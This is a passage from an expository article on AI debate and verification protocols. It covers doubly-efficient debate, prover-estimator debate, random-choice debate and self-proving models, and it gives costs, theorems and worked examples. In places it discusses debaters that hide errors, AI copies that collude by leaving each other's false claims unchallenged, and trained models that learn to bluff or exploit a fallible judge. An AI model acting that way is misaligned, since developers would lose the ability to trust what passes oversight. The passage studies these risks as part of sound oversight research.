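For example, if the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, their sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. If A stated a probability of 75%, they record "yes", because 0.43 is below 0.75. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is truly random and neither copy sees the other's number before choosing its own, so a dishonest debater can't steer the outcome. With a language model, one can get such a copy by removing the earlier messages from its context.

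If B never objects, the last recorded answer decides the debate. If B objects, the judge puts the disputed question to a large number of people, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the probability A stated.

One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the plan, A must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A leaves one out and claims there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If B objects, human raters examine only that study, and A wins if about three quarters of them find such a flaw.

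### How strongly the result reacts

No finite number of answers can show whether a probability is exactly right, so A can misstate its probabilities slightly without getting caught. One such lie is harmless, but a computation may have millions of steps. If A shifts the probability at each of T steps by as little as 1/T in its favour, the shifts can add up to a large change in the result.

The theorem therefore needs a limit on how strongly the computation reacts. Let O be the true oracle and O′ any other. The computation M has the limit K at O if, for every input,

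|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · max |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|,

where the maximum runs over all questions z. If no answer's probability changes by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the result's probability then changes by less than K tenths of a point.

A computation that asks one randomly chosen question and repeats the answer has a K of about 1. The even-or-odd computation is much more sensitive. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions and everyone answers no to all of them, so the number of yeses is certain to be even. If the chance of a yes rises to 0.1% on each question, the number has about a 43% chance of being odd. K is about 1,000 here and can never be much larger than the number of steps. The paper argues that it hardly makes sense to compute such a quantity from real people's answers.

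Majority votes fall in between. If opinion on a question is evenly split and the computation takes the majority of 101 answers, K is about 8. Asking more people makes the result more reliable when there is a clear majority, but it also magnifies the effect of a small shift in opinion when the vote is close.

The costs of the three protocols are as follows, leaving out constant factors except in the last column's first two entries:

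| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | T log T | memory × log T | at most 1 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | ℓ log T | at most 1 |
| Cross-examination, random answers | K²T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

The first two always give the right result if the side with the correct answer plays honestly. In the third, the theorem guarantees that an honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

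### Twenty million answers

For a fixed K, the number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is very large. The published protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192d² ln 100 answers after an objection. For K = 1, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. At a minute each, they would take one person about 160 working years. The majority vote with K = 8 requires about 1.3 billion answers.

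Without debaters, one could run the computation once with real people answering every question. This takes at most T answers and gives the right result with probability above 2/3, which is better than the 3/5 that the debate guarantees. So once B objects, the debate saves human work only for computations with more than 20 million judgements, even when K is 1. Reducing the chance of a wrong result from 40% to 1% would also require repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result.

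This is less discouraging because the judge asks questions only if B objects, and B loses almost every time it objects to an honest A. If training works well, objections should therefore become rare.

Much of the number also comes from choices that simplify the proof. The constant 150 keeps undetected lies from shifting the result by more than 1/150. With d = 10K in the same proof, undetected lies can shift the result by up to 1/10, but an honest A still wins at least 54% of the time and a dishonest A at most 48%. For K = 1, the judge then needs about 88,000 answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would cut either number by a factor of six. Either number would still grow with K², because measuring a probability K times as precisely takes K² times as many samples.

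*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves a version of this theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. This version uses a slightly weaker condition on how the computation reacts and counts only oracle queries as time. The protocol itself generates the random outcomes, so the debaters don't supply the numbers. The constants also differ from the published ones, so the figure of 20 million belongs to the written proof. According to the paper, readers should trust the Lean version if in doubt. In the online discussion *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

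### How well the honest debater has to know people

The honest debater also has to do more work when answers are random. In the published strategy, it estimates each probability by querying its own oracle 192d² log(100T) times. For K = 1 and a million steps, that is about 80 million queries per step, or 8 × 10¹³ in total. An AI system answers these queries by prediction, so no person has to. The total is polynomial, but it is far more work than carrying out the task itself.

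A model that could state the probability directly wouldn't have to sample, but it would still have to be extremely accurate. The proof assumes that an honest A is within 1/(8d) of the truth, which for K = 1 is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The judge rejects A's probability if it differs from the raters' answers by 1/(4d), or about 0.17 points. If A says that 75% of people would find a flaw in the caffeine study and the true figure is 76%, A almost certainly loses once B objects, although no reasonable person would call it dishonest. With d = 10K, the judge's limit would be 2.5 points, which is still demanding.

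*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that its model may give AI systems too much credit here. It leaves open whether honest debaters could succeed with approximate predictions, and what happens when the people who answer for the judge are wrong about some questions. Treating answers as random accounts for disagreement between people, but not for a mistake that most people make.

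### The argument has to exist in full

All three protocols start from a computation that both sides can carry out in full. In many tasks, the AI system has no instructions for how to proceed, so the paper adds an opening move in which A proposes a solution. The debate is then about a procedure for checking that solution.

In the caffeine example, the researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning. A proposes a plan for answering the question and justifies each part of it. The checking procedure is to confirm that every part of the justification is clearly correct, and then carry out the plan. If the plan is bad, B looks for the part of the check that fails.

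The time limit covers only the checking. An honest A receives the solution without having to compute it, just as the prover in a cryptographic protocol may already know the factors of a number. The theorem therefore does not bound the time it takes to think of a good plan.

When everyone has access to the oracle, this opening move lets debate cover the problems in NP, or in MA if the checking is randomized. These are the problems whose solutions people could verify, given enough time, by examining a written argument of polynomial length. This falls well short of the PSPACE problems that debaters with unlimited computation can settle.

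The protocol makes A write out every step of an argument, and B can check every step of anything that A can write down. This stops obfuscated arguments from working, but it also means the protocol can't help with a true claim whose only known justification is too long to write.

There may be many claims of this kind, and some need little computation. A neural network may recognize a tumour in a scan after a few billion multiplications. A could write out every multiplication and the judge could check any one of them, but this would prove only that the network produced that output, not that there is a tumour. To show that there is a tumour, A needs an argument whose steps a radiologist could assess, and the network may not work in a way that provides one. The paper notes that powerful AI systems may reach answers in polynomial time without any transcript that people could check, and asks whether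 some other form of debate could handle them.

### How much of the debate does the judge have to read?

People spend time reading as well as answering, so another measure is how many bits of the debate and the input the judge reads. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call the smallest possible number a problem's debate query complexity. The judge in this model is a fixed procedure without a human oracle, and the debate can be any length.

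For a problem that a circuit with S gates can solve, the judge needs to read at most log S + 3 bits, with logarithms to base 2. Debater A writes down the value of every gate, and debater B writes down the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log S bits, then reads three more bits: A's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits.

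In another protocol, the judge reads one more bit than the depth of the circuit. The circuit has only "and" and "or" gates, and one debater claims that its output is 0 while the other claims that it is 1. An "and" gate outputs 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so at such a gate the first debater points to an input that it says is 0. An "or" gate outputs 1 only if one of its inputs is 1, so there the second debater points to an input that it says is 1. They move down the circuit until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge reads. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a billion gates in 1,000 layers, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 33.

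The judge can't do much better than this. The value of each bit it reads can determine which position it reads next, so a judge that reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to read at least log n bits. Flipping coins hardly helps, since a judge that errs at most a third of the time still needs to read at least log n − 3 bits.

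It would be very hard to prove that some natural problem needs much more. If a problem in NP required log n + 6 bits, then log S + 3 would have to be at least log n + 6, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. After decades of work, the best such bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues know of for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

### Logarithmic reading and unlimited debaters

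Their main theorem shows that a judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm an advice string of polynomial length, which depends only on the input's length and may be very hard to compute.

The proof that all these problems qualify starts with an ordinary debate for a PSPACE problem. The judge normally reads the whole debate and runs a polynomial-time computation on it. Instead, A carries out the judge's computation and writes down every gate value, and B names a gate where A made a mistake. The judge's circuit has polynomial size, so a gate's address has length proportional to log n.

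For the other direction, suppose that the judge reads at most a·log n bits, for some constant a. It can then read at most nᵃ different positions over all possible debates, and the debaters can skip any round that contains none of them. The advice string can supply a polynomial-size table of what the judge reads next after each sequence of bits. The resulting debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, so its outcome can be decided in PSPACE/poly.

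The paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is the lower limit, and the theorem allows a constant factor on top of it. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, a gate's address alone takes 60 bits and the total is 63, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Honest debaters need less for a known circuit, where they only have to evaluate its S gates and compare the results. But for PSPACE problems, they must first play the original debate perfectly, which may require an exponential search. Writing out the judge's computation reduces the judge's work but not this search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with human judgement as an oracle.

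The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they are to assess. Most of the 33 bits are an address, which a computer can look up. But if the value of the disputed gate depends on whether a passage of a contract is sound, a person has to read the passage and whatever it refers to. The cross-examination protocol with an oracle accounts for this by including the length ℓ of the question in the judge's time.

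### Do the debaters have to be equal, and one of them truthful?

Chen and colleagues designed protocols with a single prover partly because they distrust debate's assumptions. In their view, debate requires that both AI models have proper incentives to debate, that they have equal computational abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially worrying.

The theorems for doubly-efficient debate allow the liar unlimited time, so a stronger opponent gains nothing from extra computation. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the task and, when answers are random, to predict people accurately. Below that level, it can lose badly. Suppose A writes a transcript with 10¹⁵ steps and hides one error in it, while B has time to check only 10¹² steps. If B doesn't know where to look, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

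The objection about equal abilities does apply to the debaters' knowledge of people. The definition gives both sides the same oracle, so it assumes that an honest debater can predict human judgement as well as the liar can. A liar that knows people better could object exactly where the honest debater's probability is slightly wrong.

One can meet it by having two copies of the same system debate, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly predict that a lawyer would approve a passage, A includes the passage in good faith and B doesn't object. The judge never asks the lawyer, because only an objection leads to a question. A random check might find the mistake, but only if such mistakes are common.

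The theorems don't assume that either debater wants to tell the truth. They show that on every question, the side with the correct answer has an efficient honest strategy that wins more often than not. Since the game is zero-sum, a debater that only wants to win has a reason to use it. Irving and colleagues had to hope that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. The theorems prove this for arguments short enough to write out, given accurate predictions of human judgement.

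But a good strategy helps only if training finds it, and the paper's conclusion is conditional on training succeeding. If B learns to find only 90% of the errors that A hides, one false claim in ten gets through. The two systems might also learn to leave each other's errors alone. The zero-sum reward discourages this during training, but there is no reward afterward, and the developers trust whatever B doesn't challenge. The protocol therefore can't prevent a false claim from passing if both systems prefer to let it through.

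A single-prover protocol doesn't have this weakness, because its verifier looks for errors itself. But random checks are enough only for robust computations. When a single wrong answer can change the result, the verifier has to rely on a rival prover that has an incentive to find the error.

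## Can an honest debater win on roughly its opponent's budget?

In theory, an honest debater can defeat a false argument without finding the flaw in it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al.) describes a protocol in which debater B only has to say how likely each part of debater A's argument is to be wrong. B needs more computation than A, but only by a polynomial factor that doesn't depend on how hard the parts are to check. But a true claim is guaranteed to win only if small errors in the parts of its argument have little effect on the conclusion.

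The protocol is a form of recursive debate. Like the original proposal, it follows a single path of ever smaller claims, so A only has to write out the parts of its argument along that path. In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out the whole argument.

The first version appeared in a June 2025 preprint, but its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's six authors. The July 2026 revision uses a different definition of stability, the condition that limits the effect of small errors.

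### One round of the debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses the analogy of reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can't say where the bugs are, and the author may not know either, but both should expect some. In prover-estimator debate, B can express this kind of doubt, and A then has to show that B's estimates are wrong.

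The rounds count down from d to 0, and a number ρ, which is at least 1, determines how fast the rewards grow. At the start, A says whether the main claim is true, and B gives a probability p that it is. The protocol draws "true" with probability p and pays A 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches A's answer. Each round k, from d down to 1, then goes as follows:

1. A says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
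2. A splits the current claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "most of them must be true", says how the claim follows from them.
3. B gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination using B's probabilities and applies the rule. Let M be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. A receives (M − p)/ρ^k if it said "too low", (p − M)/ρ^k if it said "too high", and otherwise nothing.
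5. A picks a subclaim to continue with, and B's probability for it becomes the new p.

In round 0, a person judges the remaining claim. The person's verdict replaces M, and A receives the full difference. B loses whatever A gains, and the amounts can be negative.

The draw in step 4 only tests whether B's new probabilities agree with its previous one, without using the true answers. The human verdict is the only outside evidence, so the last round counts most.

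For example, suppose a true claim rests on a majority of three subclaims, all true, with d = 1 and ρ = 1.5. If B is honest, every probability is 100%. A earns 1/1.5², or about 0.444, at the start and nothing afterwards.

If B says that the main claim is only 70% likely, A's expected payment at the start falls to 0.311. A then says "too low", and B has two options:

- B can tell the truth about the subclaims. The majority then comes out true every time, and A receives (1 − 0.7)/1.5 = 0.2.
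- B can keep up the lie by giving each of the three pairs of subclaims a 10% chance of being false together. The majority then comes out true 70% of the time, as B said, and A gains nothing on average. But B now puts each subclaim at 80%. A picks one and says "too low", the person judges it true, and A receives 0.2.

Either way, A's total is about 0.511, so B has lost by lying. In the second case, B's error shrank by a factor of 1.5, from 30 to 20 percentage points, but the reward for pointing it out grew by the same factor. In general, if B misstates the main claim's probability by e, it saves e/ρ^(d+1) at the start and loses at least e/ρ^d later.

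### An argument with one hidden flaw

In the factoring example, A claims that none of its ten intervals contains a factor. One does, but neither debater can tell which. B has run a primality test, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0. It then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and gives each a 1/10 probability of being the false one, or 1/q in general.

Every combination that B considers possible makes the main claim false, so these probabilities agree with B's first answer, and A gains nothing from the draw.

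A must now pick an interval and bet on whether B's 90% is too high or too low. Suppose the next step settled whether the interval contains a factor. If A says "too low", it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The opposite bet also averages zero.

If A splits its chosen interval into ten again, B gives each smaller interval a 1% chance of containing the factor, and after another round, 0.1%. These low odds put B at a disadvantage in the original debate, because B had to choose where to look. Now A has to choose, and it gains only if it can tell where B's estimates are inaccurate.

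B has to say how the subclaims depend on each other. If it gave each one an independent 10% chance of being false, all ten would be true about 35% of the time. That would contradict B's first answer of 0, and A could collect the difference.

If A knew where the flaw was, it could pick that interval, answer "too high" and gain 0.9. Under the theorem, B can call A's program to prevent this, so B can use anything A can recognize. Irving told a reader who asked about this case that the setting gives both debaters the same heuristics. He expects the protocol to fail if A is a stronger or very different model that B can't defend against.

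### The two halves of the theorem

The theorem applies to questions of length n drawn from some distribution. A's average reward may exceed what its correct answers earn by at most η, the allowed error.

- Completeness: suppose that, except on a fraction γ of the questions, A can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, and that, except on another fraction γ, the argument is stable. Then an honest A has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever B does.
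- Soundness: for every strategy of A there is a B such that A's average reward is at most P(A's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. This B is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that can call A at each gate.

The O notation omits constant factors. Completeness holds even against opponents with unlimited computing power. Soundness holds for any argument A makes, even one that is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can settle. An A that always lies earns at most η on average.

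For the two halves to be useful together, η has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η = ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is a small fraction. If the conditions for completeness hold on all but a fraction ε of the questions, and training reaches a point where neither debater can improve much, then A answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly. For ε = 1%, that is fewer than one in twenty.

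The equilibrium in this result is Stackelberg, meaning that one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. A commits first because the proof can only construct B for a particular A.

### Why a good estimator exists

The proof starts with a B that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, and improves it in small steps. Suppose this B gives a thousand subclaims a probability of 50% each, and A's program can pick out 200 of them, of which 180 are true. By saying "too low" about those 200, A would gain 0.4 per bet on average. The proof therefore adds a correction that raises B's probability for any subclaim A's program picks out. If A's program can still exploit B's probabilities with some other test, the proof adds another correction.

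It stops when every test f that is built from A's program, with values between −1 and 1, satisfies

|average of f on the true answers − average of f on answers drawn from B| < δ.

B's probabilities may still be far from the truth on individual questions, but the payment in each round is one of these tests, so A can expect to gain at most 2δ per round.

A standard theorem about online gradient descent, which corrects estimates step by step, shows that the proof needs only on the order of 2^(2q)/δ² corrections. Each correction adds a test with about qn steps and q calls to A. Writing out B's probabilities for all 2^q combinations adds another factor of 2^q. Since the rounds share the allowed error, δ is about η/(2d). Multiplying these factors gives the size of B in the theorem.

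Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because checking whether a test still works requires comparing B's probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The finished B contains a list of corrections rather than those answers. The proof shows that a fairly short list is enough but doesn't give a fast way to find it.

Training would have to find such a B from the rewards alone, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, who has written about AI safety with Irving, suggested that the existence of small circuits might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

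### How small errors affect the conclusion

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever B's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, B's probability for the claim they support is within ρε of the truth.

Suppose a claim about statistics is true if most of 600 published papers support it, and 400 do. To overturn the majority, B has to declare at least 100 of those 400 papers wrong. To make the claim look 20% likely to be false, B can assign a 20% chance to a random 100 of them being wrong. Each of the 400 papers then has a 5% chance of being wrong, a quarter of the error in the conclusion, so ρ = 4.

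The value depends on both the rule and the true answers:

| Rule | True subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 of 3 | 1.5 |
| Majority | 400 of 600 | 4 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 | 50 |
| All must be true | 10 of 10 | 10 |

With 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single mistake reverses the result, so B can assign a little doubt to each of the 50. Robust computations, which Chen and colleagues verify with a single prover, have a limited ρ too. If changing 1% of the answers can't change the output, ρ is at most 100.

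Without stability, a true claim can lose. Suppose an honest A presents ten true subclaims that must all hold, with d = 1 and ρ = 1.5 as before. B says that the claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is wrong, with probability 1/10 for each. A gets nothing at the start and nothing from the draw. A then picks a subclaim, says that B's 90% probability of it being true is too low, and earns 0.1 when the person confirms that it is true. An honest B would have lost 0.444, so B does better by lying.

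This is the same answer that protects B against a hidden flaw. Here there is no flaw, but B loses very little by claiming one. Setting ρ to 10 would solve the problem, since an honest B would then lose 0.01 and a lying one 0.1, but the reward for honesty would shrink tenfold with every round.

The soundness proof doesn't use stability, so a dishonest A gains nothing by making its argument unstable. If developers wrongly assume that arguments are stable, the protocol will fail to reward honest answers, but it won't start rewarding false ones.

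The 2025 preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The revision uses marginal probabilities, which describe each subclaim on its own. The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose the majority of three true subclaims decides the result, and B is off by at most 1% on each. Under the old definition, each subclaim had at most a 1% chance of being answered false even if an earlier one was, so the chance of two false answers together was at most 0.03%. But a dishonest B can lie in a way the old definition didn't cover, by giving each pair a 0.5% chance of being answered false together. Each subclaim is then answered false with probability 1%, but the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time.

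It also allowed ρ to be less than 1, so that errors would shrink on the way to the main claim. This is impossible with marginal probabilities, because B can always assign probability ε to a set of errors that overturns the conclusion. At best ρ is 1, and errors usually grow with every level of the argument.

### What the saving comes to

A debate of d rounds calls A on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d³/η² times, because B has to produce its estimates in every round. Writing out the full argument takes q^d steps. With η = ε/ρ^(d+1), the number of calls grows like ρ^(2d), so for long arguments the debate can take less computation than writing out the full argument if ρ² is less than q.

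Majorities of three true subclaims meet this condition, since 1.5² = 2.25. The table shows what the formulas give in this case. It is arithmetic and not a measurement, and it sets the hidden constants and the factor n/ε² to one:

| Rounds d | Full argument, 3^d | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 74 | 2.0 × 10³⁵ | 1.6 × 10³⁵ |
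| 100 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ |

At 20 rounds, the debate takes nearly 90,000 times as much computation as the full argument. It first takes less at 74 rounds, when no computer could carry out either. These figures also favor the debate by setting n/ε² to one. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this factor is ten million, and the debate doesn't take less computation until 136 rounds.

A could also shorten the written argument by leaving out the third subclaim at every level, since two true subclaims are enough for a majority of three. For 20 levels this leaves 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. Since 2 is less than 2.25, the bound for the debate never falls below the number of steps in this shorter argument.

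These figures come from an upper limit on B's size, and a well-trained B might need far less. The honest A also has little to do if it can answer each subclaim directly, since it answers only 60 in 20 rounds. The theorem shows that B's additional work depends on the size and stability of the argument, and that B never has to solve the hard problems A poses. But it doesn't show that B can win on a budget close to A's in the ordinary sense.

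### What training would have to detect

Stability also determines how much more A earns by telling the truth. In ordinary recursive debate, if B has to guess, it reaches a single hidden flaw with probability 1/q^d. For q = 3 and d = 20, that is about one debate in 3.5 billion, so training would almost never punish the lie.

In prover-estimator debate, the gap between the average rewards of an honest A and an A that always lies is about 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 1.5 and 20 rounds, this is 1/4,988. That is about 700,000 times the chance of hitting a single flaw at random, but small compared with the last reward, which can be as large as 1.

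The theorem also requires training to get so close to the equilibrium that neither debater could improve its average reward by ε/ρ^(d+1) or more, which is about two millionths for ε = 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training B several times for each update to A, so that A learns by debating an opponent that has already adapted to it.

Developers can use A's average reward to check whether training has worked. If B is close to its best response, only an A that answers most questions correctly can average nearly 1/ρ^(d+1). If B is poorly trained, the average is much weaker evidence, because a dishonest A can then gain reward from B's mistakes.

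The guarantee holds only on average over the questions. Even if fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, the wrong ones could all concern the same subject, such as a program's security. The result of a single debate also doesn't show who was right, because the payments depend on random draws. An honest A may lose one debate but earn more over many.

### True arguments that don't win

A proof in which every step has to be correct has poor stability. If it consists of 1,000 steps in a single list, ρ is 1,000. A could instead combine the steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on for ten levels. Each level then has ρ = 2, but over ten levels these multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is no better than the single list. Honest provers of long theorems would have to write out their proofs or accept a tiny reward.

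Beth Barnes made this objection to the 2025 version, and it still applies to the revision. She thinks the protocol doesn't solve the examples that led her and Christiano to describe obfuscated arguments. In those examples, the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

She would like a protocol that can detect when debaters could quickly find a flaw if there were one. Debaters who understand the mathematics behind a primality test, for example, can soon tell whether a proposed lemma is right. A protocol that used this knowledge could accept the proof that the test works while rejecting the factoring argument. Prover-estimator debate judges stability only by how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so it classifies both arguments as unstable.

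A can make some fragile arguments stable by adding more evidence. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's proposal, A supports each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote, an idea from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies all use the same faulty data set, the vote looks very stable and can still be wrong. Safety therefore depends on the evidence being independent, even though it doesn't depend on the argument being stable.

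The honest A must also have the correct answer to every subclaim. Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing translated examples. The model may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact, stable argument that a person could follow.

Systematic human errors cause a different problem. One reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people always overestimate the probability of claims with a positive tone. A can then choose subclaims whose tone forces B either to disagree with the judge or to contradict its own earlier estimates. Irving replied that such a bias may make the result wrong even if people judge every branch of the argument, and that changing the protocol can handle only some kinds of error.

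### Letting B choose at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, much simpler protocol for the same class of problems. A splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. B checks that A's argument isn't too sensitive to errors, and A loses at once if it is. Otherwise B picks one subclaim at random to continue with. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and A wins if its answer was correct.

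B may pick some subclaims with higher probability than others. It assigns each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that every set of subclaims whose errors would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights under this constraint is ρ, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. B uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

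If A's claim is false, correcting A's wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. B therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds in each later round, so after d rounds B catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

For a majority of three subclaims that A says are all true, each weight is 1/2 and ρ = 1.5. If the claim is false, at least two subclaims are false, and B picks one of them with probability at least 2/3. The chance that B picks a false subclaim in all 20 rounds is at least 1 in 3,325. About 15,300 debates, each using one human judgement, would catch a false claim with 99% probability. At a minute per judgement, one person would need about 32 working days.

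B only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are true, so an A with more knowledge gains no advantage. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and B can use the same strategy against every A. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither needs to know the other's strategy to do well.

An honest A wins every run as long as the person agrees with all its answers. But if A mispredicts one human judgement in a thousand, it loses about 15 of the 15,300 debates, while a liar may lose only five. The number of losses can distinguish the two only if A mispredicts people less than about once in 3,325 judgements.

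Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. They assume that each step at the bottom of the argument depends on a different oracle query, and they count B's queries as well as the judge's. For any protocol that makes m queries, there is some set of oracle answers that, if changed, would reverse the argument's conclusion but have at most an m/ρ^d chance of affecting the protocol's outcome. Deciding the claim correctly at least 99% of the time therefore takes at least 0.98 · ρ^d queries, or about 3,260 in the example.

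For a proof in which every step must hold, ρ^d equals the number of steps, so B and the judge together have to check nearly all of them. Sum-check avoids this kind of limit by evaluating the formula at new points, which nobody can do with human judgement. Li and colleagues suggest that B might exploit A's limited computing power, but they don't have a protocol that does so.

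## What happens when trained models take the prover's part?

Completeness guarantees only that a successful honest prover exists. To train a neural network for that role, a developer also needs a training method that finds such a prover, and the network must be able to do the computation. This has worked for simple arithmetic, where a small model learned to prove 96% of its answers. Results are more mixed when the verifier is itself a fallible model. Provers lose some accuracy when they make their solutions checkable, and debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

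### What a reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the model earns a reward only when the verifier accepts, it can learn only from proofs that succeed. These are rare when a proof takes many rounds, because one wrong message usually leads to rejection. A model that gets each of 60 messages right with probability 90% completes about one proof in 560. At 50% per message, it would complete about one in 10¹⁸, and training would never get started. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, point out that classical proof systems do not guarantee that an almost honest prover can convince the verifier.

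A verifier that is sound against every prover almost never rewards a false claim. If training fails, the model can't prove its answers, but it hasn't learned to lie, as it might with a fallible judge. Suppose a complete honest argument always wins such a judge over, but the model has enough computing power to finish one only 30% of the time, while a bluff wins 40% of the time. Training then makes bluffs more common.

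### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues train what they call self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove its correctness to a fixed verifier program. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s. The model may still fail on some inputs, but the bound s holds for every input. A user can therefore check each answer instead of relying on the model's average accuracy.

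The researchers tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 21, the answer is 3, and the proof consists of the numbers −2 and 3. The verifier checks that 3 divides both 30 and 21, and that −2 × 30 + 3 × 21 = 3. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 3. The verifier sends no queries to the prover and never accepts a wrong answer. The honest prover also needs little computation, because Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, quickly finds both the answer and the proof.

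The model was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only 6.3 million parameters. Transcript learning trained it on examples of successful proofs. The researchers followed this with reinforcement learning in one run and, in another, added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
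| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. After plain transcript learning, though, it gave the right answer but failed to prove it for nearly four pairs in ten. Including intermediate steps in the training examples closed most of this gap. A model that could carry out only as many steps as its examples showed would fail on every pair that needs more. Every model did better than this limit, so the models did more than imitate the steps.

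Reinforcement learning doesn't need example proofs, but it was slow. It took four million iterations to raise the share of answers the model could prove from less than half to 78.3%, while transcript learning took 100,000 iterations. It also has to start from a model that can already prove some answers, because the method changes the model only after the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many developers now use on full-scale language models, as an implementation of this method.

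Transcript learning needs someone to produce the successful proofs. If the protocol is doubly efficient, the developer can run the honest prover. Otherwise, the developer can sometimes start with a solution and build a problem to fit it. For example, the prime factors of p − 1 are useful for certifying that p is prime, but they are hard to find when p is large, so the developer can choose the factors first. Multiplying 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 210, and 211 happens to be prime, so 211 and these factors make a training example. However, the model may learn the patterns of the method that generated the problems, and then do badly on problems from elsewhere.

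Longer proofs can also require more training examples. Amit and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of examples needed grows at most with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, so a proof twice as long may need four times as many examples. One assumption is that the training objective is concave, which generally isn't true of neural networks, so the theorem is only a rough guide to real training.

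### When the verifier also has to learn

For many tasks, nobody can write a verifier program. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed training the verifier as well as the prover. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is right, and the verifier tries to find the correct answer.

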